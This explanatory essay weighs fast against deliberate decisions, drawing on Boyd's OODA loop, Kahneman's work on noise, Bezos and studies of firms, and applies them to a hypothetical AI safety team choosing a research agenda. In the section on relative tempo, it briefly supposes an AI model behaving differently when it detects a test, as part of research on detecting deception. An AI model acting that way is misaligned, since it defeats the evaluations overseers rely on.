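# Speed versus deliberation: when slowing a decision pays, and what short AI timelines change

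## What is the dispute between speed and deliberation?

People who study decisions disagree about how much deliberation is worth the time it takes. One tradition runs from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned strategist, to the advice investors give startup founders. It holds that whoever decides faster tends to win, and that time spent deliberating is mostly lost. The opposing view, which comes largely from the psychology of judgment, holds that quick judgments vary more than the people making them realise, and that careful procedure is worth the time. For decades this was an argument about armies and companies. It now matters to people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, because many of them expect to have very little time.

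### Two weeks or six months

A hypothetical team of five AI safety researchers has a choice to make this week. They can commit the next six months to one research agenda, such as detecting when an AI model is deceiving the people who oversee it, or spend two more weeks comparing that agenda with three others.

The first argument for deciding now is that the comparison takes two weeks whatever happens, and may well end with the agenda the team already had. Two weeks of research would probably also teach the team more about the agenda than two weeks of reading proposals. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Holden Karnofsky recalls a question he used to ask at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, when a project got stuck on a sub-question: would you rather spend another 100 hours on this, or write down our best guess in a few sentences and move on? Sometimes the answer was the 100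 hours, but moving on rescued projects remarkably often. He thinks that people who set no expectations about what they will finish, and by when, go into far too much depth on everything.

The case is more pressing if timelines are short, meaning that AI able to automate most AI research is expected within a few years. Nikola Jurkovic (2026) takes a strong version of this view in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most tasks). He argues that in a substantial share of possible futures, avoiding catastrophe requires pausing or drastically slowing AI development within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the team has time for one six-month agenda, perhaps two, and two weeks of comparison would use a noticeable part of the remaining time.

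The case for waiting is that the commitment lasts thirteen times as long as the comparison. If the results have to be ready in 26 weeks, a two-week comparison leaves 24. An agenda that is 10% more productive would make up for the lost time, since it would produce as much in 24 weeks as the original would in 26.4. This depends on the comparison finding the better agenda, which is a large assumption. Still, Jurkovic's own complaint gives the case some support. He thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results in the next 6 to 12 months. If he is right, choosing the wrong plan has set them back far more than a slow choice could have.

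Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, says that the available maps of what would help are inaccurate. She suspects that many people exhausting themselves on one particular path would contribute at least as much, even over five years, by building general abilities. She is writing about burnout rather than delay, but if she is right about the maps, the team has reason to distrust the first plausible agenda and also to doubt that two weeks of comparing would reveal a better one.

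Part of the disagreement is about the cost of delay, which is what the team loses for each unit of time it postpones the decision. If the results must reach an AI company before it trains its next model, each week spent comparing options leaves one week less for research. If the results would be just as useful two weeks later, waiting costs little beyond salaries.

It also matters whether the decision is reversible, meaning that the team can undo it easily and in time. A research agenda may be easy to drop in week three, but it is harder to drop once the team has hired a specialist for it and promised results to a funder. A switch in month five is also too late if the results are due in month six. A team that plans to start now and switch if things go badly may also not notice that they are going badly. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied biased judgment, observed in McKinsey Quarterly's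 *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that people reach conclusions early, on very little information, and then look selectively for evidence that agrees with them.

Analysis paralysis, finally, is deliberation that continues after its expected benefit has fallen below the loss from delay. When that happens depends on the decision, so two months may be sensible for an irreversible choice, even though two weeks may be too long for a team whose members already agree.

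This matters for AI safety in late 2026 because there is new evidence that AI research itself is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). On that estimate, a six-month research plan now spans about as much change in the models as a year-long plan used to. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI found only a small increase when it used a similar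 measure on its own models, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Forecasts differ accordingly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down, while most of the safety community puts the extreme risks a few years away, according to Mother Jones.

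### Decision hygiene

Much of the modern case for deliberation goes back to *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), which Kahneman wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that should agree, and distinguish it from bias, which is the average error. In a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony gave the example of a kitchen renovation, where everyone underestimates how long it will take (bias) and everyone's estimate is different (noise).

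Professionals' judgments of the same case can differ widely. Senior leaders at one investment firm gave all their analysts the same financial data on the same company. The analysts were supposed to use the same methods, but any two valuations differed by 44 percent on average, and the leaders had been unaware of the variation. Nobody seems to have run the same exercise on AI safety agendas, but agreement is unlikely to be better there. Valuing a company from its accounts is a fairly standardised task, while people assessing safety agendas do not share a method.

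Decision hygiene is the book's remedy: routine procedures that reduce error in judgment without knowing in advance which error will occur. Sibony compares it to washing your hands, which prevents an illness that you never get to identify. Three of the practices would suit the five researchers:

- Each person makes a judgment alone before the group discusses it, and the group then averages the results or combines them in some other way.
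- People compare the options with one another instead of scoring each on an absolute scale, because one person's "four out of five" is another's "three".
- Where a rule or an algorithm can do the job, it replaces case-by-case judgment. That removes the noise, though a badly built rule can introduce a bias of its own.

Kahneman regarded independence as the "real deep principle" here, in an interview excerpted by Conversable Economist (2022). Sibony uses the example of a meeting to explain why. If three people each write down a forecast of next year's inflation, their numbers will be quite different. If the boss speaks first and gives reasons, the other two drift towards the boss's number, and their disagreement disappears before anyone can learn from it.

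Decision hygiene doesn't have to be slow. The five researchers could each rank the four agendas in private in an hour or so, compare rankings over lunch and still decide this week. They could also spend the whole fortnight in meetings where the most senior person talks first, which would take longer and involve no decision hygiene. So preferring quick decisions doesn't have to mean making careless ones.

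Decision hygiene takes time and effort, and Sibony concedes that reducing noise is not always worth it. He gives the price to offer for a company as an example of a decision that probably does justify the effort. How often the practices are worth the time is an empirical question. People in a hurry have a reason to skip them in any case, because they can see the hour that the private ranking took but not the mistake it prevented.

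### Langley's two errors

In 1995 the management scholar Ann Langley described how decisions can go wrong through too much analysis or too little, in an MIT Sloan Management Review article titled *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”*. She opens with a complaint by the businessman Ross Perot about General Motors. Perot said that where he came from, if you saw a snake, you killed it. At GM, he said, you hired a consultant on snakes, then formed a committee, then talked for a couple of years while the snake kept crawling around the factory floor.

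Langley describes paralysis by analysis as a retreat into abstraction and conservatism, with an obsessive reliance on numbers and reports. Its opposite, extinction by instinct, is making ill-conceived and arbitrary decisions without systematic study or reflection. She borrowed the expressions from an earlier management textbook and calls both extremes deadly.

Her pair is useful because people who admire speed tend to remember only stories like Perot's, while people who admire procedure tend to remember only the noisy analysts. Either set of stories can be accurate and still not help anyone tell which error a particular team is about to make.

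Langley's extremes concern how much formal study goes into a decision, and only indirectly how long the decision takes. A committee can delay a decision for months without studying anything. So paralysis by analysis in her sense overlaps with analysis paralysis as defined above but isn't identical to it, because a firm could commission too many reports and still decide on time.

Langley identifies three types of situation that lead organisations to analyse too much and three that lead them to analyse too little. According to the article's abstract in MIT Sloan Management Review, she concludes that the causes are often structural, so simply telling managers to be more or less analytical is unlikely to help. In her notes, she says her data suggested that conflict and uncertainty lead people to produce more analysis, which sometimes has little effect on what they decide. She also cites older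 research which found that small organisations are more centralised than large ones and, as a result, make decisions very informally. AI safety has plenty of conflict and uncertainty, and many of its organisations are small, so the field could plausibly produce a great deal of writing about strategy while individual teams choose projects on a founder's hunch.

### Four meanings of speed

The word "speed" is also confusing, because people use it for four things: time to decide, time to carry out a decision, hours worked, and time to respond to a rival. This dispute is about time to decide, which runs from seeing that there is a choice to committing to an option. For the five researchers, that is the two weeks.

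The six months is the time the team takes to carry out its decision. Better tools can shorten it without anyone deciding faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that the success rate of the company's coding agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If tools like these cut the team's agenda from six months to three, a wrong choice would waste three months instead of six, so there would be less reason to deliberate. But a team that thinks for a fortnight still decides slowly, however fast it then carries out the decision.

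Working longer hours is also different from deciding sooner, though appeals to urgency often mix the two. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez urges listeners who have been waiting for the right moment to move into AI safety now. She also says that she would like to spend the next year in a normal job with normal hours, but won't. A listener could agree with her about deciding sooner but not about working harder, or the reverse.

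There are separate reasons for caution about long hours. Salamon says that skipping sleep may make sense if the emergency lasts five hours but makes little sense if it lasts a year. Karnofsky remembers GiveWell trying to publish recommendations for five charitable causes by Thanksgiving 2007. The staff pulled all-nighters and cut a lot of planned content, but the first cause went up on December 6 and the last ones came out, he believes, in about May. He says they missed the deadline because they had no idea how much work was ahead of them, not because they were lazy, and working longer days could not fix that.

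Tempo is the rate at which a person or group goes from noticing a change to acting on it, often measured against a rival's rate. Deciding takes up only part of that interval. A firm that decided last year how it would answer a price cut can respond within hours, however long it spent deciding. Tempo matters most when the other side reacts, as in air combat, from which Boyd developed his ideas about speed. A group lobbying for a new AI law has opponents who will answer its moves, but nobody is trying to outmanoeuvre the five researchers' choice of agenda. They do face a deadline, because AI progress may overtake their work, but that deadline doesn't shift in response to their plans.

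## What did John Boyd claim about speed?

John Boyd flew F-86 fighters in the last months of the Korean War, taught air combat, and helped design the F-15 and F-16 before he retired from the US Air Force in 1975. He then studied military history from the Second World War back to Sun Tzu, looking for what the winners had in common. He presented the results as briefing slides, almost never as prose, and kept changing them until shortly before he died in 1997. Air University Press printed the best-known version, from 1987, in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

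John Boyd is usually remembered for claiming that whoever decides faster wins, which is close to what he said. But his explanation of why speed wins applies only to certain opponents.

### From dogfights to the OODA loop

Boyd starts with aircraft, arguing that a good fighter needs to gain and lose energy (roughly, speed and height) quickly while turning more tightly than its opponent. A pilot with an enemy on his tail can then slow and turn so sharply that the enemy overshoots him. When chasing, he can stay inside the turn of an enemy who tries the same maneuver. Boyd calls these abrupt changes fast transients, and top speed alone would not produce them.

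He then applies the idea to conflict in general. He says that to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better, get inside the opponent's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, which he calls the OODA loop. For example, a pilot sees the plane ahead begin to bank (observation), recognises the start of a left turn (orientation), picks a turn that will cut it off (decision) and moves the stick (action). If the plane ahead has already reversed by then, the pilot has responded to a turn that has ended and has to start the cycle again from a worse position.

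Boyd's opening examples are the F-86 against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea, Germany's defeat of France in 1940, and Israel's 1976 raid to rescue hostages at Entebbe. His aim was to compress his own side's time and stretch out the adversary's. So he cared much more about the gap in speed between the two sides than about how quickly either acted. A side that cannot speed up can still widen the gap by hiding its movements or feeding the enemy false information.

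### Why the opponent is supposed to collapse

Boyd thought that deciding a little sooner than an opponent could damage the opponent's ability to decide at all, a far bigger advantage than the small head start it would normally give. By the time the opponent acts on his picture of what is happening, the situation has changed. He sees events that don't fit, so the other side looks unpredictable. He is under threat and can't wait for things to become clearer, so he overreacts to some events and underreacts to others. Those mistakes leave him with an even worse picture when the next change comes. In an army, the confusion also spreads between people. Commanders stop believing reports, units stop trusting each other, and eventually the army can't act as a whole.

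Chet Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, reduces this to a short chain in which operating inside the loop produces ambiguity, and ambiguity plus menace produces panic, confusion and disorder. He then asks his audience whether this is true and agrees with their experience, which is a fair question because few measurements support the theory. He also stresses that one surprise is not enough, and that the faster side has to keep changing the situation before the other side has worked it out.

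One of Boyd's historical cases is the Mongol invasion of the Khwarazmian state in central Asia in 1219–20. The Mongols had fewer troops and split them into widely separated columns, which normally lets an enemy destroy the columns one at a time. Boyd thinks they succeeded because they had better intelligence, communications and mobility, and used propaganda and terror to play on the enemy's fears. They seemed to come from nowhere and to be everywhere. Speed helped, but an equally fast army without the intelligence or the propaganda might well have lost.

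Boyd's summary of tactics combines speed with two other qualities. He wants his side to go through the loop "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". An army that moves fast along an obvious route does little to confuse its enemy. He also warns that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to chaos on one's own side. Units that all decide quickly but differently can confuse each other as much as they confuse the enemy.

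### Orientation and the final diagram

Boyd thought orientation was the most important part of the loop, because it shapes what people notice as well as what they decide. A general who is sure the attack will come in the north will read troop movements in the south as a feint, and if he sends more scouts south, he may read their reports the same way. Boyd traced a person's orientation to genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and unfolding circumstances.

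An organisation can therefore save a lot of time if its members already see things alike. Boyd advised putting people with different skills through a wide variety of situations together, until they form similar mental images of what is going on. They then need fewer orders and reports, and an enemy who listens in learns less. He called this emphasising the implicit over the explicit.

Boyd didn't settle on a drawing of the loop until 1995, in a four-slide briefing called *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. (A printing error cut off part of the drawing in the 2018 book, but Air University Press' *Errata* sheet has all of it.) Observations feed into orientation, where cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis all affect one another. Orientation feeds into a decision, which Boyd labels a hypothesis, and the decision feeds into an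 action, which he labels a test. The results feed back into observation.

Two more arrows, labelled "implicit guidance and control", run straight from orientation to observation and to action. The arrow to action bypasses the decision. An experienced pilot who glimpses an attacker behind him breaks into a turn without weighing the alternatives, because he has practised that response for years. The arrow to observation works similarly, since the same pilot knows where to look without thinking.

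Boyd called the stock of such responses an implicit repertoire. It lets people act quickly, but they build it slowly, through training before the fight, and it covers only situations that resemble the ones they have practised. Boyd says people need analysis and synthesis across a variety of fields to develop new responses for unfamiliar situations. Citing him as an argument against deliberation therefore ignores the part of his theory that explains where quick responses come from.

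### How this became "the faster loop wins"

Boyd had his largest institutional success with the US Marine Corps. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, credits Boyd, General Al Gray and Colonel Mike Wyly with the Corps' adoption of manoeuvre warfare. The doctrine aims to break up an enemy's ability to act as a whole rather than wear down his forces through attrition. For five years Boyd taught the doctrine to every Marine officer who took the basic course at Quantico.

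A much simpler version of Boyd's theory spread further. After the 1991 Gulf War, commanders and news anchors credited the American victory to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle". The historian Martin van Creveld compared the losing side to a chess player who gets one move for every two of his opponent's. Stephen Robinson quotes this comparison in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* to explain the basic idea. Hammond complains that people usually picture the loop as four arrows in a circle, a diagram that Boyd never drew and that omits most of the theory.

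Van Creveld's comparison with chess overstates how reliably speed helps. An extra move in chess is nearly always worth having because the player can see the whole board, but a commander who is wrong about where the enemy is may be worse off for having moved twice.

Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, develops this objection in *Speed versus Quickness*. He thinks that people confuse quickness with raw speed, and that focusing on absolute speed can lead them astray. He imagines an attacker who spends months persuading a defender to expect the attack in the wrong place. The defender has the faster loop, but when the attack comes, he rushes in the wrong direction faster than the attacker could have moved.

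The example loosely follows the Normandy landings of June 1944. The Allies invented an army under General Patton to convince the Germans that the invasion would come at the Pas de Calais. They were also reading coded German messages, so they could check whether the Germans believed the story and adjust it. Hitler and his high command held back tank reinforcements long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead. German units on the ground went through their loops faster than Allied ones, but Spinney says Boyd would have called the deceiver quicker, because the deceiver controlled the pace and shape of events.

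This interpretation defends Boyd against a crude reading, but if the quicker side is whichever side controls events, then "the quicker side wins" is nearly true by definition. The claim is only useful if someone can tell in advance which side is quicker. In Spinney's example they could, by asking which side knew what the other was thinking, but the answer depends on information and hardly at all on how long either side took to decide. Six months later the Germans organised their Ardennes offensive over secure land lines, which the Allies could not intercept, and completely surprised the Allies.

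Boyd is partly to blame for the confusion, because audiences could reasonably conclude that he was telling them to hurry. On the blog that carries Spinney's note, Richards counts 319 slides that Boyd made before his final briefing. Only five use the phrase "OODA loop" on its own, and none of those defines it. But Boyd did quote Napoleon's boast that he might lose a battle but would never lose a minute, and a German general's principle that each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage.

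### The kill ratio in Korea

The best-known evidence for the loop is the fighting between F-86 Sabres and MiG-15s over Korea. The US Air Force claimed to have shot down ten MiGs for every Sabre it lost. This puzzled Boyd, because the MiG could climb and accelerate better, and he didn't think better American training fully explained the gap. He argued that the Sabre's bubble canopy let pilots see more and its hydraulic controls let them switch quickly from one manoeuvre to another, so Sabre pilots completed their loops sooner and MiG pilots could not keep up.

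Boyd later denied that the loop came from Korea. Roger Spiller, who taught at the US Army's staff college, had written that it did, and Boyd answered in the margin that he got it from flight tests of two prototype fighters in the 1970s. But Korea was his most prominent example when he briefed in 1978, and Robinson shows that his admirers kept repeating that example. The strategist Colin Gray cited the 10-to-1 ratio in the passage where he called Boyd an outstanding theorist of strategy.

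Historians have since put the ratio much lower. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* page still gives about 8 to 1. Michael Hankins, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, considers five or six to one reasonable, according to Air & Space's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the Early Jet Age*. Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson estimate that Sabres destroyed 566 MiGs and that about a hundred of the 224 Sabres lost went down in air combat, according to The National Interest's *Cold War Battle in the Sky*. Robinson gives their exact ratio as 5.8 to 1. Thomas McKelvey Cleaver gives the lowest estimate, between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1.

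The estimates differ partly because of how people counted kills and losses. Cleaver says that the Air Force judged its commanders in Korea by MiG kills, and that the commanders lowered the standard for a kill to raise their counts. By 1952 they accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill even if nobody had seen the MiG go down. A Sabre that returned to base damaged and never flew again did not count as a combat loss.

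Dildy and Thompson break down the Sabres' kill ratio by opponent, which is more informative than any overall figure. The ratio was only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions, but about 9 to 1 against all other MiG units. American pilots had bubble canopies in both sets of fights, so the canopy can't explain the difference. The controls might explain a little, because later Sabres had more responsive ones than the first model. The skill of the MiG pilots is a much more obvious explanation. The Soviets replaced the two elite divisions with inexperienced ones in early 1952, and the newcomers had no veterans to learn from.

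Robinson collects several other explanations:

- At very high speeds the MiG could flip into a spin, and American pilots probably took credit for some of the resulting crashes.
- Sabres ambushed MiGs near their airfields. One Russian historian attributes almost half the losses of the two replacement divisions between January and August 1952 to attacks during take-off or landing.
- Soviet pilots had orders not to cross the coast or go near the front line, so damaged American planes could escape out to sea.
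- The Sabre pilots had better gunsights, helmets and pressure suits.

Boyd was also in a poor position to notice the problem. He reached Korea in March 1953, when Sabre numbers had just risen sharply and Soviet pilots were avoiding fights. He flew 29 missions, when about 100 was typical. Pilots who had fought in 1951 remembered something closer to a draw.

A defender of Boyd could reply, consistently with his later work, that training is part of orientation, so a better-trained pilot has a better loop. But then the loop adds nothing to the ordinary view that better pilots win, unless someone can show that they won by completing the cycle sooner rather than by, say, shooting more accurately. Robinson points out that the recent detailed histories of these battles don't use the OODA loop. He still regards it as a useful tool for pilots, and says he accepted the 10-to-1 figure in a book on Boyd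 until Hankins corrected him.

### The dispute over Boyd's German sources

That book, *The Blind Strategist* (2021), also attacks Boyd's evidence from the Second World War. Boyd relied heavily on German operations, and Robinson charges that he trusted accounts that historians later exposed as dishonest. Generals such as Heinz Guderian and Erich von Manstein had written self-serving memoirs, and the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart had tried to claim credit for inventing blitzkrieg. At conferences in 1979 and 1980, Boyd and his allies questioned two former German generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, who contradicted many of their assumptions. Robinson says Boyd ignored what the generals said and went on misrepresenting the evidence.

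Ian Brown's review *Opportunity Lost* (2021) praises the history of the German myths in Robinson's book but rejects the charge that Boyd deceived people. Brown, a Marine officer who has written his own book on Boyd, points out that the only spoken briefing Robinson used dates from 1978, before the conferences. The Marine Corps archive holds 33 slide versions of that briefing, several from after the conferences, and 44 versions of Boyd's other briefings, all from after 1980. Brown also found a recording from about 1986 in which Boyd calls Liddell Hart's best-known book "a lot of garbage". In a 1989 talk, Boyd named Liddell Hart six times, Sun Tzu 37 times and Clausewitz 46 times.

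Brown is convincing on Boyd's honesty and on Liddell Hart. He does less to support the theory, and he concedes that the generals' testimony raises valid questions about it. Boyd may have revised a great deal after 1980, but his 1987 slides still use the fall of France as an opening example and cite Balck as an authority on trust between commanders and subordinates.

Even with better sources, Boyd's cases could not have isolated the effect of tempo. Richards reproduces a chart in which Boyd lists seventeen blitzkrieg campaigns, twelve of them successful. All five failures were German, and three were in Russia, where the defenders had survived the first shock and had time to learn. The chart includes no slower campaigns for comparison, so we cannot tell from it how many of the twelve a more methodical army would also have won.

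### When relative tempo can win

If Boyd's mechanism is real, it requires an opponent whose understanding of the situation can break down and who has to keep reacting anyway. It also requires repeated moves, because people recover from a single surprise. Spinney notes that the German army recovered from Normandy well enough to get many of its troops out before the Allies finished encircling them. Finally, the faster side needs quick feedback on whether its moves are working, as the Allies had from the decoded messages, because otherwise it is only guessing more often.

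The five researchers have no opponent, but they may still gain from speed, because Boyd's diagram also describes learning. If each decision is a hypothesis and each action a test, a team that runs more tests in a month may learn more, provided it gets reliable results back quickly. If the researchers choose the agenda on detecting deception, the model could resemble an opponent in one way, by behaving differently when it detects a test. They want to understand the model, though, and disorienting it would probably make its behaviour harder to interpret.

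The theory fits a contest over an AI law better, at least in the final days. When a hostile amendment appears the night before a vote, a group that can answer it by morning has an advantage. The theory fits less well over longer periods, because a bill can take a year and campaigners may wait months to find out whether an argument worked, so they get few chances to build up a lead. Confusing opponents is also risky in politics, because undecided legislators see the same manoeuvres, and a lobby that keeps surprising everyone could easily drive them away. Boyd recognised a version of this problem in war, and his grand strategy includes drawing the uncommitted towards one's own side.

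Companies building advanced AI have rivals, release models repeatedly, and can see fairly soon how customers respond. But a faster company probably cannot disorient a slower one. When one developer releases a better model, the other's managers may be alarmed, but they can continue their own training runs and copy whatever worked, so the contest is more like a running race than a dogfight. Deciding faster might still help a company in more ordinary ways, which is a question for studies of firms.

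Boyd's stronger effect would also be a strange goal in this race. He hoped to make an enemy over- and under-react until it could no longer cope. A developer in that state might cut its safety tests short or dismiss a warning. If its system turned out to be dangerous, the company that had outpaced it would be in danger too.

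## Do companies that decide faster do better?

Companies that decide faster do somewhat better on average. *Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 127 studies of speed in firms and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how quickly firms decide and how well they perform. This modest correlation doesn't show that deciding faster causes better performance. Startup founders usually make stronger claims for speed, though they disagree about why it helps.

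### What founders say about speed

The best-known slogan for deciding fast is Facebook's "move fast and break things". The idea behind it was that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg (2012), in *Facebook IPO*, defended speed in a letter to investors when the company filed to sell shares to the public. In the passage on speed, which NBC Bay Area printed, he says that moving fast lets the company build more things and learn faster. He thinks most companies slow down too much as they grow because they fear mistakes more than losing opportunities.

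Zuckerberg is relying on learning by shipping, in which a company releases something unfinished, watches what people do with it, and improves it. He called this the Hacker Way, and VentureBeat quotes his view that hackers regard nothing as ever complete. Suppose one team releases a rough feature every week while another spends ten weeks polishing one. After ten weeks the first team has seen ten sets of reactions and the second has seen one. That is a big advantage if the reactions are informative and the failures do little harm. This is often true of a website, where a company can remove a confusing button the same afternoon, though it cannot take back private data it has leaked.

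Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, based his advice on this difference. In Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, he divides decisions into two types. Type 1 decisions are one-way doors, meaning they are hard to reverse, and he wants people to make them slowly and with a lot of consultation. Type 2 decisions are two-way doors, which the company can reverse if they turn out badly, so a small group or one person with good judgment should make them quickly. Bezos thinks most decisions are Type 2. He worries that large organisations use the slow process for nearly everything, and so become timid and stop experimenting.

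Some of Amazon's failures were inexpensive to reverse. The company tried two ways of letting other people sell on its site, Auctions and zShops, and both failed. The third, Marketplace, accounted for close to half of the units sold on Amazon by 2015. Bezos adds that payoffs in business can be very uneven. A bet with a 10% chance of returning 100 times the stake fails nine times out of ten, but on average it returns ten times the stake. A company that can afford the failures should make a lot of these bets, and it will make fewer if each one needs months of approval.

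The 70% rule comes from the following year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?* Bezos says there that people should probably make most decisions with around 70% of the information they wish they had, because anyone who waits for 90% is usually being slow. He says this depends on being good at noticing and correcting bad decisions. Nobody can measure what share of the desired information they have, so the rule is only advice to stop gathering information earlier than feels comfortable. It also matters which information is missing, and a manager who knows everything about a product except whether it is legal should probably find that out before deciding.

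In the same letter, Bezos recommends that people who disagree say so and then commit anyway. He once told a team at Amazon Studios that he had doubts about a show they wanted to make, but committed to it in the same reply. He points out that the decision would have taken much longer if the team had needed to convince him. Amazon has kept the doctrine since he stepped down as chief executive, and its letter for 2024 explains the two kinds of door again.

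Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, and Chris Yeh give a different reason for speed in their book *Blitzscaling*. They argue that some startups should grow extremely fast, and accept the waste this causes, to capture a market before anyone else does. This makes most sense where size itself attracts customers. People choose a payment app partly because their friends already have it, so the first app to become large may keep its lead even if a better one comes along.

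Bezos's and Hoffman's advice can conflict, although people quote them as if they agreed. By Bezos's test, a startup should decide slowly whether to hire 500 people and sign leases in twenty cities, because it can't cheaply undo that decision.

### Eight computer makers

The classic study of fast decisions in firms is *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), by the Stanford management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt. She chose the microcomputer industry of 1984 and 1985, when demand was growing by more than 10% a year, IBM had entered the market and the technology kept changing. Her group interviewed every member of the top management team at eight firms with 50 to 500 employees. They asked mainly for facts, such as what each executive had done and when, and pieced together the history of ten major decisions.

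Eisenhardt measured each decision from the team's first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, until the team committed to a choice. Four of the firms took between six weeks and four months, and the other four took between six and eighteen months. Two firms, which she calls Triumph and Omicron, both had to decide whether they needed a new strategy. Triumph took six weeks to choose a strategy and a new product, schedule three product releases and redo its budget for the year. Omicron took about a year to decide that it needed a new strategy and another six months to choose one.

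The fast teams often used more information than the slow ones, but of a different kind. Executives at a firm called Zap checked orders daily and engineering schedules weekly, and claimed to measure everything. The fast firms averaged 2.5 regular meetings a week to review their operations, while the slow firms averaged one. Omicron's executives, meanwhile, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. Eisenhardt concludes that real-time information about a firm and its market speeds up decisions, while attempts to predict the future do not.

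Her measure of decision time leaves out the hours that Zap's executives had spent watching their figures before any decision came up. That was a kind of deliberation done in advance, much as Boyd's pilots practised their responses before the fight. So a firm that wants to decide in three months, as Zap did, may first need meetings like Zap's to review its figures.

The fast teams also considered more options, and considered them at the same time. They looked at three or four in all but one of their decisions, while the slow teams never looked at more than two. When Zap was about to run short of cash, it explored a strategic alliance, a bank loan, venture capital and a sale of shares, and it negotiated with several possible partners at once. After its first choice of partner walked away, the president quickly made a deal with the second. A slow firm, Presidential, worked on a single product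 option for nine months. When that option collapsed, the team had no alternative ready and needed another five months to find one.

Eisenhardt suggests that considering several options at once saves time because people find it hard to judge one thing by itself. Someone buying a car, for example, wants to look at a few others before deciding. People pursuing several options also get less attached to any of them, and can drop one when bad news arrives. The fast teams kept this manageable by analysing each option quickly, while slow teams could spend most of a year analysing one in depth.

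Chief executives at the fast firms asked the whole top team for their views but relied most on one or two experienced people, whom Eisenhardt calls counsellors. Triumph's new chief executive found nobody suitable on his team, so he hired a consultant he had known for about 15 years, a 55-year-old who had run two companies. Three of the slow firms had no counsellor. Omicron had two, aged 32 and 33, and colleagues described one as afraid of managing. Eisenhardt thinks an experienced adviser helps partly by giving a nervous chief executive the confidence to act.

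The teams argued about the same amount but ended their arguments differently. All the fast firms used what one executive called "consensus with qualification". The team tried to agree, and if it couldn't, the chief executive decided, often together with the head of the relevant department. Presidential, a slow firm, waited for everyone to agree. One of its vice presidents said this gave everybody a veto, and one dispute there ended only when several of the opponents left the firm.

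Putting one person in charge did not guarantee speed. Alpha's autocratic chief executive worked alone on a new product for most of a year, and then his whole team opposed it. Because the annual meeting was less than a month away, he forced through a different product that nobody had seriously analysed, so the decision involved both of Langley's errors.

The fast firms did well afterwards. Sales rose by 50% at Zap and Triumph, and by 500% at Promise, a very young firm. Of the slow firms, Neutron went bankrupt within a year and Presidential's sales fell by 30%. Alpha's sales fell by 1%, although it became profitable. Omicron replaced its chief executive with someone colleagues described as much more decisive, and its sales then rose by 50%.

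Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance "tenuous" and warns that an impulsive chief executive making snap decisions might get fatal results. In her data, sales at all four fast firms were already rising in 1983–84, while sales at the slow firms were flat or falling, so some of the success may have come before the quick decisions. But two of the fast firms were losing money at the time, which makes it harder to argue that they decided quickly because they were financially comfortable. She also drew her conclusions about speed from the same eight firms she uses to illustrate them, so only studies of other firms could test whether they hold more widely.

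### Larger surveys of firms

For *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (2003), Baum and Wally collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. Firms that made strategic decisions faster tended to have higher growth and profit later. The results also suggest that a firm's market and structure affect its performance partly by changing how fast it decides. Centralisation, for example, may affect performance in this way. Eisenhardt had found no link between centralisation and speed, but she could easily have missed one with only eight firms.

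Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020) found a more complicated answer among British firms in *Deciding Fast*. They approached 236 companies and got complete answers from 117, each about one recent strategic decision, such as launching a product, buying another company or reorganising. In every firm, one senior manager rated how fast the decision had been and described the market. A second manager rated how well the decision had turned out, so that one manager's good mood could not raise both scores.

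Speed by itself did little to explain decision quality. Other factors, including the firm's past profits and how thoroughly the team had analysed the decision, explained 25% of the variation. Adding speed raised that to 26%, but it rose to 38% when the researchers allowed the effect of speed to depend on the market.

Shepherd and colleagues classified markets by how quickly and unpredictably they changed and by how rich they were in opportunities. In fast-changing markets, quicker decisions turned out better when opportunities were plentiful, but worse when competition was strong and there was little room to grow. In slow-changing markets, speed made no clear difference. They report that an earlier study by Judge and Miller similarly found that fast decisions were associated with good performance only in fast-moving industries. The results also suggest that Eisenhardt studied a setting that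 favoured speed, since her industry was growing rapidly as well as changing.

One explanation, which Shepherd and colleagues emphasise, is that firms in rich markets have the resources to repair their mistakes. Their measure of hostility partly reflects this, because one of its three questions was whether a false step could mean the company's undoing. A hostile market in this study is therefore partly one where decisions are hard to reverse, so the finding is close to what we would expect from Bezos's distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions.

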